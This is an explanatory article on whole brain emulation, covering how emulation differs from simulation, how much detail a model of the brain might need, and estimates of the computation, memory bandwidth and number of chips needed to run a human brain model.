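# Whole Brain Emulation as a Route to Machine Intelligence: Hardware, Demand and Timelines

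## What whole brain emulation is and what it requires

Whole brain emulation, popularly called mind uploading, is a proposed method of making a machine intelligence by copying a brain. Researchers would preserve a brain, scan it finely enough to recover its structure, and use the scan to build a program that behaves as the brain did. Nobody has done this for a human or a mouse, and the most complete models so far, of worms and flies, reproduce only a small part of what those animals do.

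Scientists would like emulations so that they can stop, alter and rerun a brain, and clinicians would like to test treatments on them. Some people hope that an AI system with the architecture of the human brain would be easier to align with human values (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). An older hope is survival, since a working copy of a person would be a kind of back-up.

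### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. Liu and Writer, in a video script on brain emulation, give the example of a program that emulates a handheld games console. It carries out the console's low-level operations on a different machine, so that games written for the console can run there. The program reproduces the contents of the console's memory and the rules for changing them. It doesn't need to model the electrical currents in the chips, because the games depend on nothing finer than the memory and those rules. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied the idea to brains in an Oxford technical report, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

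Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation more strictly. A brain in state x(t) at time step t, with inputs I, moves to state x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with state X(t), update rule F and output function G simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f once each program state is paired with a brain state. Applied literally, this definition would rule out brains, because circuits of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, and two chaotic systems that start in slightly different states soon diverge. They therefore suggest a softer test, in which the program's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original brain might have done.

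Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could write convincing new entries in the diarist's style and with the diarist's opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentioned, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none. A diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, because many different inner workings could have produced the same pages. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, classifies ChatGPT and similar systems as simulations, however well they imitate people, because their internal workings are very unlike a brain's.

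### Neurons, synapses and the level of detail

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that do most of its signalling, and about 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another, or roughly 2,000 synapses per neuron. A neuron collects signals mainly through branching fibres called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane rises far enough, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a longer fibre, the axon, to the synapses at the far end. There the spike usually releases chemicals that cross a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres and make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Most differences between people's brains probably lie in this wiring and in the strengths of the synapses.

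We don't know how much detail an emulation must include beyond the brain's wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven possible levels, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. They concede that emulation is feasible only if, at some level above the lowest, the finer details matter only through their combined effects. Physicists call this scale separation. A turbulent fluid lacks it, but a laser has it, since a model of the light as a whole predicts what the laser will do without following each atom.

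In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants placed the necessary level of detail between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks ions, currents and the concentrations of small molecules inside parts of each cell. A poll of a few specialists is weak evidence, and the question is still open. Zanichelli and colleagues list as a central unknown whether a faithful model needs glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, or the neuromodulators that shift the behaviour of whole circuits. Schons's working definition of a faithful emulation includes a verified wiring diagram, diverse cell types, neurons divided into compartments, interacting neuromodulators, the growth and pruning of connections, and a virtual body. Zanichelli and colleagues call an emulation "whole" only if it covers at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain.

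### The requirements, in order

To emulate a brain, technicians must first preserve it chemically before it decays. They then cut it into thin sections or swell it in a gel, and image every part in enough detail to follow the thinnest fibres and find the synapses. This process destroys the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom looked at ways of scanning a living brain and thought the prospects were poor.

To turn the images into a model, software has to trace each neuron through millions of pictures, locate its synapses, identify its type and estimate the parameters that govern its behaviour. The model also needs rules for how each type of neuron and synapse responds to its inputs and changes with use. Anatomy alone does not provide these rules, so researchers record the activity of neurons in living animals and adjust the model until its firing rates and timing match the recordings. Researchers can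 do very little recording of this kind in humans, so the rules for a human emulation would have to come largely from smaller animals, from cells grown in dishes, or from a yet-to-be-developed method of inferring a neuron's function from its structure and chemistry.

Running the model then requires enough memory to hold its state and enough processing power to update it. The model also needs a real or simulated body in some kind of environment, because a brain without senses or muscles has nothing to respond to and no way to show what it can do. The roadmap assumes that parts of a body will be enough.

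Checking the model comes last, though in practice the results would send researchers back to every earlier stage. They can compare the model's activity with recordings they did not use to fit it, or use it to control a virtual body and compare the movements with the animal's. Sandberg and Bostrom propose training an animal before the scan and then testing whether the emulation has kept the trained response. A match on these tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because very different parameter settings can produce similar activity. The model may match the recordings for the wrong reasons, which makes it a simulation by the definition above. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want tests that interfere with the system, for instance by silencing chosen neurons in both the animal and the model and comparing what follows. A failure at this stage may mean that the scan missed something important,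 and by then the brain has been destroyed, which is a strong reason to practise on mice.

### Fast signalling and slow change

A brain computes and rewires itself at the same time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo skeptical of emulation's usefulness, sorts these processes by timescale. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Recent use temporarily strengthens or weakens a synapse over a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds. Long-term plasticity changes synaptic strengths over minutes to hours. Over days to weeks, the brain grows new synapses and prunes old ones, which changes the connectome.

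Neuroscientists understand the fast end of this range far better than the slow end. Decades of experiments support the equations for how signals spread through a neuron. To learn the rules of lasting change, researchers would want to watch the same synapses for days in a working brain. But the microscopes that resolve synapses across a whole brain destroy the tissue, so each brain can be imaged only once. Existing models of plasticity reproduce what happens under particular laboratory stimuli, but nobody knows whether they hold for brain activity in everyday life.

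Errors in the slow rules could matter a good deal. According to the memo, common antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair memory formation, and sleep loss disrupts memory consolidation, whereas patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Drugs and injuries disturb the brain in very different ways, so the comparison proves little about how precise the rules must be. But it does make it plausible that an emulation could talk sensibly and be recognisably the person, while its moods and learning had drifted as if under a drug.

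Most demonstrations so far avoid the problem by leaving out long-term plasticity, which produces a frozen emulation. It can react and draw on what the brain knew when it was preserved, but it cannot form new memories, and according to the memo its behaviour would probably stay plausible for only seconds or minutes. A frozen copy of a lawyer might answer a question about contract law, but it could not read a case file in the morning and argue from it in the afternoon. It clearly could not master an unfamiliar subject over several weeks. It is uncertain how much useful thought it could still do, because people solve some new problems by recombining what they already know.

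### Why copy a brain at all

Emulation is attractive as a route to machine intelligence because it might not require researchers to understand how intelligence works. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulator needs a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that determine how it changes from one moment to the next, but not an explanation of why a piece of cortex is organised as it is or how intelligence arises from it. For example, if the brain binds ideas together through synchronised rhythms, and those rhythms emerge from the properties of neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythms even if nobody knows what they are for. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

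In 2008 this seemed to give emulation an advantage over the rest of AI, because it had a definite goal and a list of tools to improve, while nobody could measure how far ordinary AI was from success. LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation* records a more optimistic view, that faster processors and finer scans are the only innovations required. That view leaves out the rules that neurons and synapses follow.

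Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, doubts that anyone can do without the higher-level understanding. In *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* he describes neurons in the hypothalamus that release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses every few minutes while a mother suckles her young. One sentence is enough to state what these cells do, but researchers took decades to build a model of individual neurons from which the pulses emerge, even though the cells are unusually accessible and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce. Byrnes also discusses animals that learn to avoid a food if they fall ill hours after eating it. Molecular changes lasting three to eight hours in neurons of the insular cortex seem to carry the memory of the taste. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on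 the past few seconds would be unable to make sense of data from such cells.

The roadmap had already acknowledged that emulation needs some understanding of function, if only to know which data to collect and whether the result is right. The dispute is over how much, and Byrnes's cases suggest that it needs much more than the optimists supposed. They don't refute the narrower claim that one could copy intelligence without a general theory of it. Byrnes also agrees with his opponents that the work should start with a human connectome.

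Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of whole brain emulation through science fiction to a 1989 technical report by Ralph Merkle, who thought a full analysis of the human brain's connections was "only a few decades away", and to the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) gave the first popular description in technical terms, in which software replaces a conscious brain neuron by neuron. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson published the first study of how copyable minds would affect an economy. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007 with specialists in neuroscience, scanning, computing and nanotechnology. They wrote it to turn a speculative idea into a list of required technologies, explicit assumptions and experiments that could prove those assumptions wrong. It also estimates computing needs and dates. It does not cover ethics,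 personal identity or economic consequences, and they called it a first draft.

### Three goals under one name

A forecast for "whole brain emulation" may refer to any of three achievements, and they need not arrive together.

One is a generic human-like brain. To meet the roadmap's standard, it must show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of humans. Such a program would think and learn as people do, but it need not remember anyone's life, and its makers could fill gaps in one scan with data from other brains.

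Copying a particular person requires more. The emulation must keep most of that person's memories and skills, and its activity must resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's. In the limiting case, people who knew the original could not tell the two apart. The makers need that person's own wiring rather than an average of many people's. The roadmap lists consciousness and personal identity as separate criteria, and does not try to settle whether the copy would be conscious or whether it would *be* the person.

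The remaining goal is AI that borrows from partial brain models. An engineer who learns from a scan how a circuit stores memories can use the same method in an otherwise artificial system, without emulating a whole brain. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this neuromorphic AI and warns that work on emulation could produce it along the way. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that researchers must make partial emulations before whole ones, and that other AI developers will be able to use the partial ones. That sequence is plausible, but the borrowed parts may not be worth much to developers whose own methods already work well.

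These goals are easy to confuse. When Muehlhauser (2014), in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, asked the neuroscientist Randal Koene how much detail an emulation would need, he first had to specify which of the roadmap's criteria he meant. He chose "social role-fit", the ability to fill a human role such as a job. A generic brain might meet that standard after training without being a copy of anyone, but a frozen copy of an expert would fail at most jobs within a day because it could not learn. A frozen emulation does not even count as a generic brain by the roadmap's standard, which includes the capacity to learn. Yet the 2026 memo judges that Schons's projections for a human emulation describe a brain that is both frozen and generic. They would therefore be too early as dates for uploading a particular person.

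## How much computation it takes to run a brain

The computing power needed to emulate a human brain depends on how much of the brain's detail the program must reproduce. Serious estimates range from about 10^13 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which is less than one graphics chip can do, to 10^43, which is far beyond any computer that engineers know how to build. This spread comes mostly from uncertainty about biology rather than about computers.

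### The roadmap's levels

Later estimates still start from the figures in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. For most of the roadmap's eleven levels of detail, they multiplied the number of items the program must track by the operations needed to update each item and the number of updates per second. The results are for a human brain running in real time.

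| Level | What the program tracks | Items | FLOP/s | Storage (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons, changing synapses | 10^15 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in parts of each cell | 10^16 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 | The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
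| 7 | The above, plus proteins and gene expression | 10^19 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 | The above, plus the states of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 | The above, plus where in the cell the complexes lie | 10^21 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 |

Emulating a brain at level 9 takes fifteen orders of magnitude more processing than at level 3. Smaller things are more numerous, obey more complicated rules and change faster, so the number of items grows by a factor of 10^8, the operations per item by 10^3 (from one to a thousand), and the updates per second by 10^4 (from a hundred to a million). Storage grows by only about seven orders of magnitude, because updating a number more often takes no extra storage.

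Some of these figures contain errors. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) points out that the entry for level 4 doesn't match its inputs, since 10^15 connections with ten operations each and a thousand steps per second make 10^19 FLOP/s. An appendix to the roadmap also gives 1.12 × 10^28 bits of memory for a brain of 10^11 neurons, with 10^4 compartments per neuron and 14 one-byte quantities per compartment. Those inputs give about 10^17 bits, but Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger number as the top of the storage range. The same appendix entry gives a processing requirement of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, apparently because it treats 1,200 operations per millisecond as 1,200 per second. The corrected figure is about 10^21 FLOP/s.

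The choice of level matters much more than any of this. Across levels 4 to 6 alone, the range most of the workshop's specialists favoured, the computation required varies by a factor of ten million.

### What neuron models capture and cost

Modellers choose an equation for the neuron and another for the synapse, and rarely think in terms of the roadmap's levels. The amount of computation depends on how many variables the equations contain and how often the program must update them.

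The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes the least computation of the commonly used models that produce spikes. It treats the cell's membrane as an electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it. The voltage V follows τ dV/dt = (E − V) + RI, where E is the resting voltage, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, and τ a constant that sets how quickly disturbances fade. When V crosses a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time, or 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s. Simulating 86 billion neurons would therefore take about 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, not counting synapses. The model can't produce bursts of spikes, and its firing threshold never shifts.

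Eugene Izhikevich's model adds a second variable for the cell's recovery after a spike. By adjusting four parameters, a modeller can make it fire regularly, in bursts, or in rapid chatter, as different kinds of real neuron do. A coarse run takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond, hardly more than integrate-and-fire. But the model's behaviour changes with the length of the time step, and an accurate run with short steps can take hundreds or thousands of operations, which is no less than much more biologically detailed models need.

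Neither of these models includes ion channels, the membrane pores that open and close to produce a spike. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley included them in 1952, in equations based on experiments with the squid's giant axon. In their model the sodium current is g m³h(V − E), where g is the largest possible conductance and E is now the voltage at which sodium ions stop flowing. The variables m and h lie between 0 and 1 and describe, respectively, how far the channels have opened and how many remain available. A third such variable governs potassium, so there are four quantities to update, including the voltage, at rates that depend on the voltage. The model reproduces the shape of real spikes and requires from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, or around 10^6 FLOP/s.

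All of these are point neurons in their basic form, with one voltage for the whole cell. Real dendrites have different voltages in different places, and some can fire local spikes, so two signals that arrive together may have a larger effect on one branch than on separate branches. A multi-compartment model captures this by dividing the cell into connected pieces, each with its own channels, and calculating the current between neighbours. The computation required rises roughly in proportion to the number of pieces. Some models have thousands, although Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough in many situations to represent how the dendrites and the cell body influence each other.

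The next level down is molecular dynamics, which simulates individual atoms. Typical runs cover picoseconds to nanoseconds of simulated time, and the longest reach a few microseconds, but an ion channel may take milliseconds or seconds to do anything of interest. Nobody could simulate even one neuron this way for a useful period. Molecular dynamics might still supply parameters for coarser models, such as how readily a particular channel opens.

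### Synapse models

The simplest model of a synapse is a fixed weight. When a spike arrives, the program adds the weight to the receiving neuron's input in a single operation. Real synapses respond more gradually, so more realistic models use a curve that rises and then decays over some milliseconds. Modellers often add a voltage-dependent term for the NMDA receptor, which passes much more current when the receiving cell is already active. More elaborate models track how many receptors are open, closed or temporarily unresponsive, and the most detailed follow the transmitter chemicals as they diffuse across the gap. Researchers mostly use the most detailed models to study one synapse at a time, because they take too much computation to run in a network.

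Synapses also strengthen or weaken with recent use. The Tsodyks-Markram model represents this with a pool of resources, where x is the fraction of the pool that is available and u is the fraction of those available resources that each spike uses. A spike's effect is proportional to u times x. The spike reduces x by u times x, and x then climbs back towards 1 over the next second or so. Recent spikes also change u, which can make a synapse temporarily more effective. The model has three variables per synapse, namely x, u and the current that the spike sets flowing. It fits laboratory recordings well for such a simple model, but it cannot store a lasting memory.

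### A moderately detailed human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues combine these parts into two reference cases. Their lower bound uses integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses with a simple response curve. The more detailed case uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses, and updates them all every 0.1 milliseconds.

In the data behind their report, each five-compartment neuron costs 3.45 × 10^6 FLOP/s, which is 345 operations per time step. Each synapse costs 8 × 10^4 FLOP/s, or eight operations per step. For the whole brain:

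- Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- Total: about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98% of the total computation. Simulating one synapse takes less than one-fortieth of the computation needed for one neuron, but each neuron has about 2,000 synapses. The total is roughly eight times the rated speed of El Capitan, a leading supercomputer of 2024, and falls between the roadmap's levels 4 and 5.

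This figure counts only the arithmetic in the equations. It excludes the computation needed to fit the model to data beforehand, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider too variable to estimate. It also excludes simulating the body and its surroundings, which takes little computation by comparison. Sandberg and Bostrom thought several hundred teraFLOPS (a teraFLOPS is 10^12 FLOP/s) would produce a convincing environment for all the senses.

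Real programs also use far more capacity than the equations imply. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 simulation on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer that was close in design to the moderate case, with 22 million six-compartment neurons and 11 billion synapses, each with three variables. The machine had a nominal capacity of 11.5 teraFLOPS and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity, enough time for about 7 × 10^16 operations at that capacity. Using the 2025 figures for operations per neuron and per synapse, the same network should need about 10^15, so the simulation used around seventy times the calculated capacity. Newer software should do better, but one would clearly have to buy a machine with a nominal capacity above 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

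### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

In another respect, the total is much too high because it assumes a clock-driven method, which updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. A typical cortical neuron fires only a few times a second at most, so in more than 99.9% of the updates no spike has arrived, and the program only moves three numbers slightly further along their curves.

An event-driven program updates the synapse only when a spike reaches it. Waiting loses no accuracy for this kind of synapse, because its variables follow known formulas between spikes. If the available resources were x₀ just after the last spike, then after a time t they are 1 − (1 − x₀)e^(−t/τ), where τ is now the recovery time, and the program can calculate that value directly. Calculating three such exponentials takes about 75 operations. Applying the effects of the new spike takes about six, passing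 the current to the receiving neuron takes two, and looking up the timing and destination takes perhaps ten more. The total is roughly 100 operations per spike.

If each synapse receives one spike per second, simulating it takes 100 FLOP/s instead of the previous 80,000. The total for all 170 trillion synapses falls 800-fold, to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

The neurons still need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, because the program has to work through every time step for them. The voltage in a Hodgkin-Huxley compartment keeps changing between inputs and follows no simple formula that would let the program skip ahead, and a dendrite may produce a local spike at any moment. The new total is about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 44 times less than before, and neurons account for about 95% of it. Even if synapses needed no computation, the total would fall only 47-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the requirement drops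 by several orders of magnitude even when neurons are still updated at every time step, but their own figure for the computation per neuron rules this out for the human brain.

The result does not depend much on how often neurons fire, which neuroscientists disagree about. Experts whom Carlsmith consulted tended to assume average rates of 1 to 10 spikes per second. He prefers 0.1 to 1, partly because spikes use a lot of energy. According to one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recording methods may also favour the most active cells. Even at ten spikes per second, the event-driven synapses would need 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is less than the neurons need.

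Some of this saving is lost in practice because spikes land at scattered memory addresses, which graphics processors handle badly. The actual gain may be closer to tenfold or twentyfold than 44-fold. In large, densely connected networks with high firing rates, tracking events may also take so much computation that the method saves little. The method is well tried, though. An IBM simulator from 2009 updated neurons on a clock and synapses by events, and neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi are event-driven throughout. Most software that runs brain models on graphics processors still lacks good support for it.

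### What learning adds

Both of the 2025 reference cases describe frozen emulations, so long-term plasticity would require additional computation. Whether anyone knows the right plasticity rules is a separate problem from how much computation they would take to run.

Most of the candidate rules would require little computation. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. The program has to apply this rule only when spikes occur. At 100 operations per event and one event per second at each synapse, this adds about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 5% of the event-driven total. The program can check slower processes, such as the growth and pruning of synapses, once a second or less often.

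The computationally demanding candidates are rules in which the calcium level inside each synapse determines how the synapse changes. Calcium varies continuously, so the program may have to update it whether or not a spike has arrived. If each update takes ten operations, updating every synapse 100 times per second would add 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s and raise the event-driven total by about half. That rate is fast enough to follow the decay of a calcium pulse, which lasts tens of milliseconds, but too slow to follow its rise, which takes about one millisecond. At 1,000 updates per second, calcium would add 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, several times everything else combined. If the program had to update calcium at every 0.1-millisecond step, the computation would exceed the original clock-driven total, and event-driven simulation would no longer have an advantage.

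A reasonable middle guess is that plasticity doubles the computation, to about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a moderately detailed emulation that can learn. Plasticity also requires the program to store more numbers for every synapse, so it may strain memory more than processing.

### Matching the brain's abilities is a different problem

Discussions of AI timelines often use a far smaller number, around 10^15 FLOP/s. It comes from Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who investigated the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than thirty experts. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed. He stresses that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus.

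His main argument starts from the number of spikes passing through synapses. He uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second through each, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 events per second in the whole brain. At the low end he allows one operation per event, to add a synaptic weight. At the high end he allows 100, which covers a published estimate of 40 operations for how a synapse's response unfolds over time and leaves some room for processes he may have missed. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks it plausible that this range also covers learning and the computation that determines when neurons fire.

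Carlsmith checks this against other methods. One scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. Moravec, for instance, estimated that doing the retina's job takes about 10^9 calculations per second, and arrived at 10^14 for the whole brain. Another method divides the brain's energy supply by the least energy that physics allows for an irreversible operation, which sets a ceiling of roughly 10^22 operations per second. Carlsmith gives less weight to the scaling method, because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, and he doesn't regard the ceiling as certain. The methods' results are at least compatible.

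Still, his 10^15 and the moderate case's 10^19 are estimates of different things. Carlsmith asks how much computation is enough to turn the same inputs into equally good outputs by any method. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might show that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the same job, but a better design might need far fewer. An emulation is more like a replica of the steel bridge, so its builder cannot save material by choosing a different design.

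Emulating a person can take far more computation than doing the same task directly. A person who multiplies two large numbers on paper keeps many neurons busy for a minute or more, while a processor gets the same answer in one operation. An emulation of that person has to simulate the neurons, including those not involved in the multiplication. It would also have to reproduce the person's characteristic mistakes. Carlsmith explicitly excludes personal identity and consciousness from his definition of performing a task.

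A faithful emulation would be one way to match the brain's abilities, so the least computation that can match them is no more than the emulation needs, and may be far less. Anyone who uses 10^15 FLOP/s to predict when emulations will arrive is therefore relying on an estimate meant for matching the brain's abilities.

Carlsmith's main method also models neurons and synapses, so the two estimates partly overlap. The event-driven synapses in the moderate case need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within his range. Most of the remaining difference comes from the neuron model. A hundred billion integrate-and-fire neurons need about 10^15 FLOP/s, while the same number of single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons need about 10^17. If simple neuron models were faithful enough, an emulation with the right wiring could run at close to Carlsmith's figure.

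### Is the moderate case too detailed, or not detailed enough?

Carlsmith gives the best general argument for less detail. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals accurately may leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. The argument is sound, but learning complicates it, because a chemical change today may not alter a signal until next week.

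There is also some direct evidence that simple models predict neurons well. In a review that Carlsmith cites, simplified models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, and 60 to 100% in one class of inhibitory neuron. Another group found that a model treating all the dendrites of a cortical cell as a single unit with one nonlinear response predicted the voltage of a detailed model of the cell with over 90% accuracy. Brains also tolerate a good deal of noise, which would be surprising if their work depended on very fine molecular events.

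These results are less reassuring than they sound. In many of the experiments, researchers injected current directly into the cell body of a neuron in a dish, bypassing whatever the dendrites do. Where the predictions were tested against a detailed computer model instead, nobody knows how good that model was. Predictions that score highly may also miss what matters. Carlsmith observes that one could predict a lot about human conversation, such as its volume and who speaks when, without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

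If the moderate case is too low, dendrites are the most likely reason. One group trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single pyramidal cell. It did so almost perfectly, but it had seven layers of 128 channels each. Networks of this general kind take 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. The brain may need less, because a network trained to imitate a cell may be an inefficient way to describe it. But Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would require 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and event-driven updating of synapses would not reduce this.

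Glia add less to the computing requirement than people sometimes assume. The brain has about 85 billion of them, nearly as many as its neurons. If each took as much computation to simulate as a five-compartment neuron, the event-driven total would roughly double. It would rise much further only if the emulation had to include their fine internal chemistry.

The computation needed to simulate neuromodulators depends almost entirely on how finely the model must track them. Because they spread through the space between cells, a program might need only one slowly changing concentration per small region, which would take very little computation. But if it has to track a hundred substances separately in every compartment of every cell, as at the roadmap's level 6, the requirement rises to 10^25 FLOP/s, which no plausible saving elsewhere would offset.

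Experts tend to disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Some start from simple models that have worked and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the cell's full complexity and want evidence before they leave anything out. A complete working model of a small nervous system would help settle this, because researchers could simplify it step by step and see when its behaviour breaks down. They don't yet have one even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

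Sandberg and Bostrom proposed the same kind of test for larger brains, starting from the most detailed model that anyone can run. They also concluded that the first emulation may need considerably more computing power than later ones, because its builders won't know which details they can safely omit until such tests are done.

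## Memory, data movement and speed limits

Most of the data in a brain simulation are the states of synapses, which are stored in memory chips beside the processor or in another machine. The program does very little computation on each one before it needs the next, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. A machine may therefore have more than enough FLOP/s and still be unable to run a brain at a useful speed.

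The rated speeds of AI chips are also misleading because they come mostly from tensor cores, circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers. A brain's wiring is sparse and irregular, so emulating it makes almost no use of these circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the human brain's requirements with Colossus, a cluster that the company xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In theory, Colossus could exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, about seven times what the moderately detailed, clock-driven emulation needs. But the ordinary circuits of an H100 reach only about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, so the whole cluster would reach 6.7 × 10^18, or half of what the emulation needs.

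### The memory wall

Over the past few decades, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data to a processor, has grown only 1.6-fold every two years, and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between chips, only 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to a 59,000-fold gain in processing speed, a 110-fold gain in memory bandwidth and a 29-fold gain in interconnect bandwidth. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

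Memory capacity has also fallen behind processing speed. In 2004 Japan's Earth Simulator ran at 41 teraFLOPS and had 10 terabytes of memory. Twenty years later, El Capitan runs at 1.74 exaFLOPS (1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s) and has 5.4 petabytes (5,400 terabytes). Speed grew about 42,400-fold between the two machines and memory 540-fold, so El Capitan has roughly one-eightieth as much memory per unit of speed.

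Extrapolating the FLOP/s trend to date the first emulation will therefore tend to give too early a year. At the rates above, a tenfold improvement takes about four years for processing, ten for memory bandwidth and fourteen for interconnect. A 2014 study that Zanichelli and colleagues cite had already identified interconnect bandwidth as a main bottleneck for networks of spiking neurons, and a 2020 analysis found that memory bandwidth and interconnect delays limited every type of neuron model it examined, from point neurons to multi-compartment ones.

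### How many chips one emulation needs

The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition gives the most detailed public estimate of the hardware for one human emulation. Its author posts on the forum LessWrong as djbinder, according to PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*, an automated news summary. The author takes responsibility for the ideas and the main text but says the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices. The chip count is in those appendices, so the arithmetic deserves a careful check.

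The count is in H100s. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to an AI chip, and can move about 3 terabytes per second in or out of it. The count assumes the moderately detailed brain model from the 2025 report, which has 170 trillion synapses and uses 16 bytes to store each one.

A clock-driven program reads all of those bytes 10,000 times per second, or 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second. Delivering that much data would take about nine million H100s, although 209,000 could do the arithmetic and 34,000 could hold the data. The memo assumes that programmers could cut the traffic about tenfold by reusing data, and estimates that 400,000 to 1,000,000 chips would be needed. A tenfold cut would still require 900,000 chips, so the lower end needs a further saving that the memo doesn't explain. Some reuse is realistic, since a program could load a synapse's data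 once and compute several time steps before moving on. But the nine million figure leaves out the traffic from writing the results back.

Event-driven updating removes most of this problem. At one spike per synapse per second, the traffic falls to roughly 1.1 × 10^16 bytes per second. A synapse still takes up its full space in memory between spikes, so the number of chips depends mainly on how much state they must hold.

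Long-term plasticity roughly doubles that state, to 32 bytes per synapse. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 saves some of that memory. The memo's lower figures also rely on pruning, or deleting the weakest synapses. The table gives the number of chips needed in each case, for the H100 and for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which was released in 2025 and has 288 gigabytes of memory.

| Case | State (petabytes) | H100s | Chips with 288 GB |
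|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, 32-bit numbers | 2.7 | 34,000 | 9,400 |
| With plasticity, 32-bit numbers | 5.4 | 68,000 | 19,000 |
| With plasticity, only short-term state in 16 bits | 4.4 | 55,000 | 15,000 |
| Memo, no pruning | 3.5 | 44,000 | 12,000 |
| Memo, moderate pruning | 2 | 25,000 | 6,900 |
| Memo, heavy pruning | 1 | 12,500 | 3,500 |

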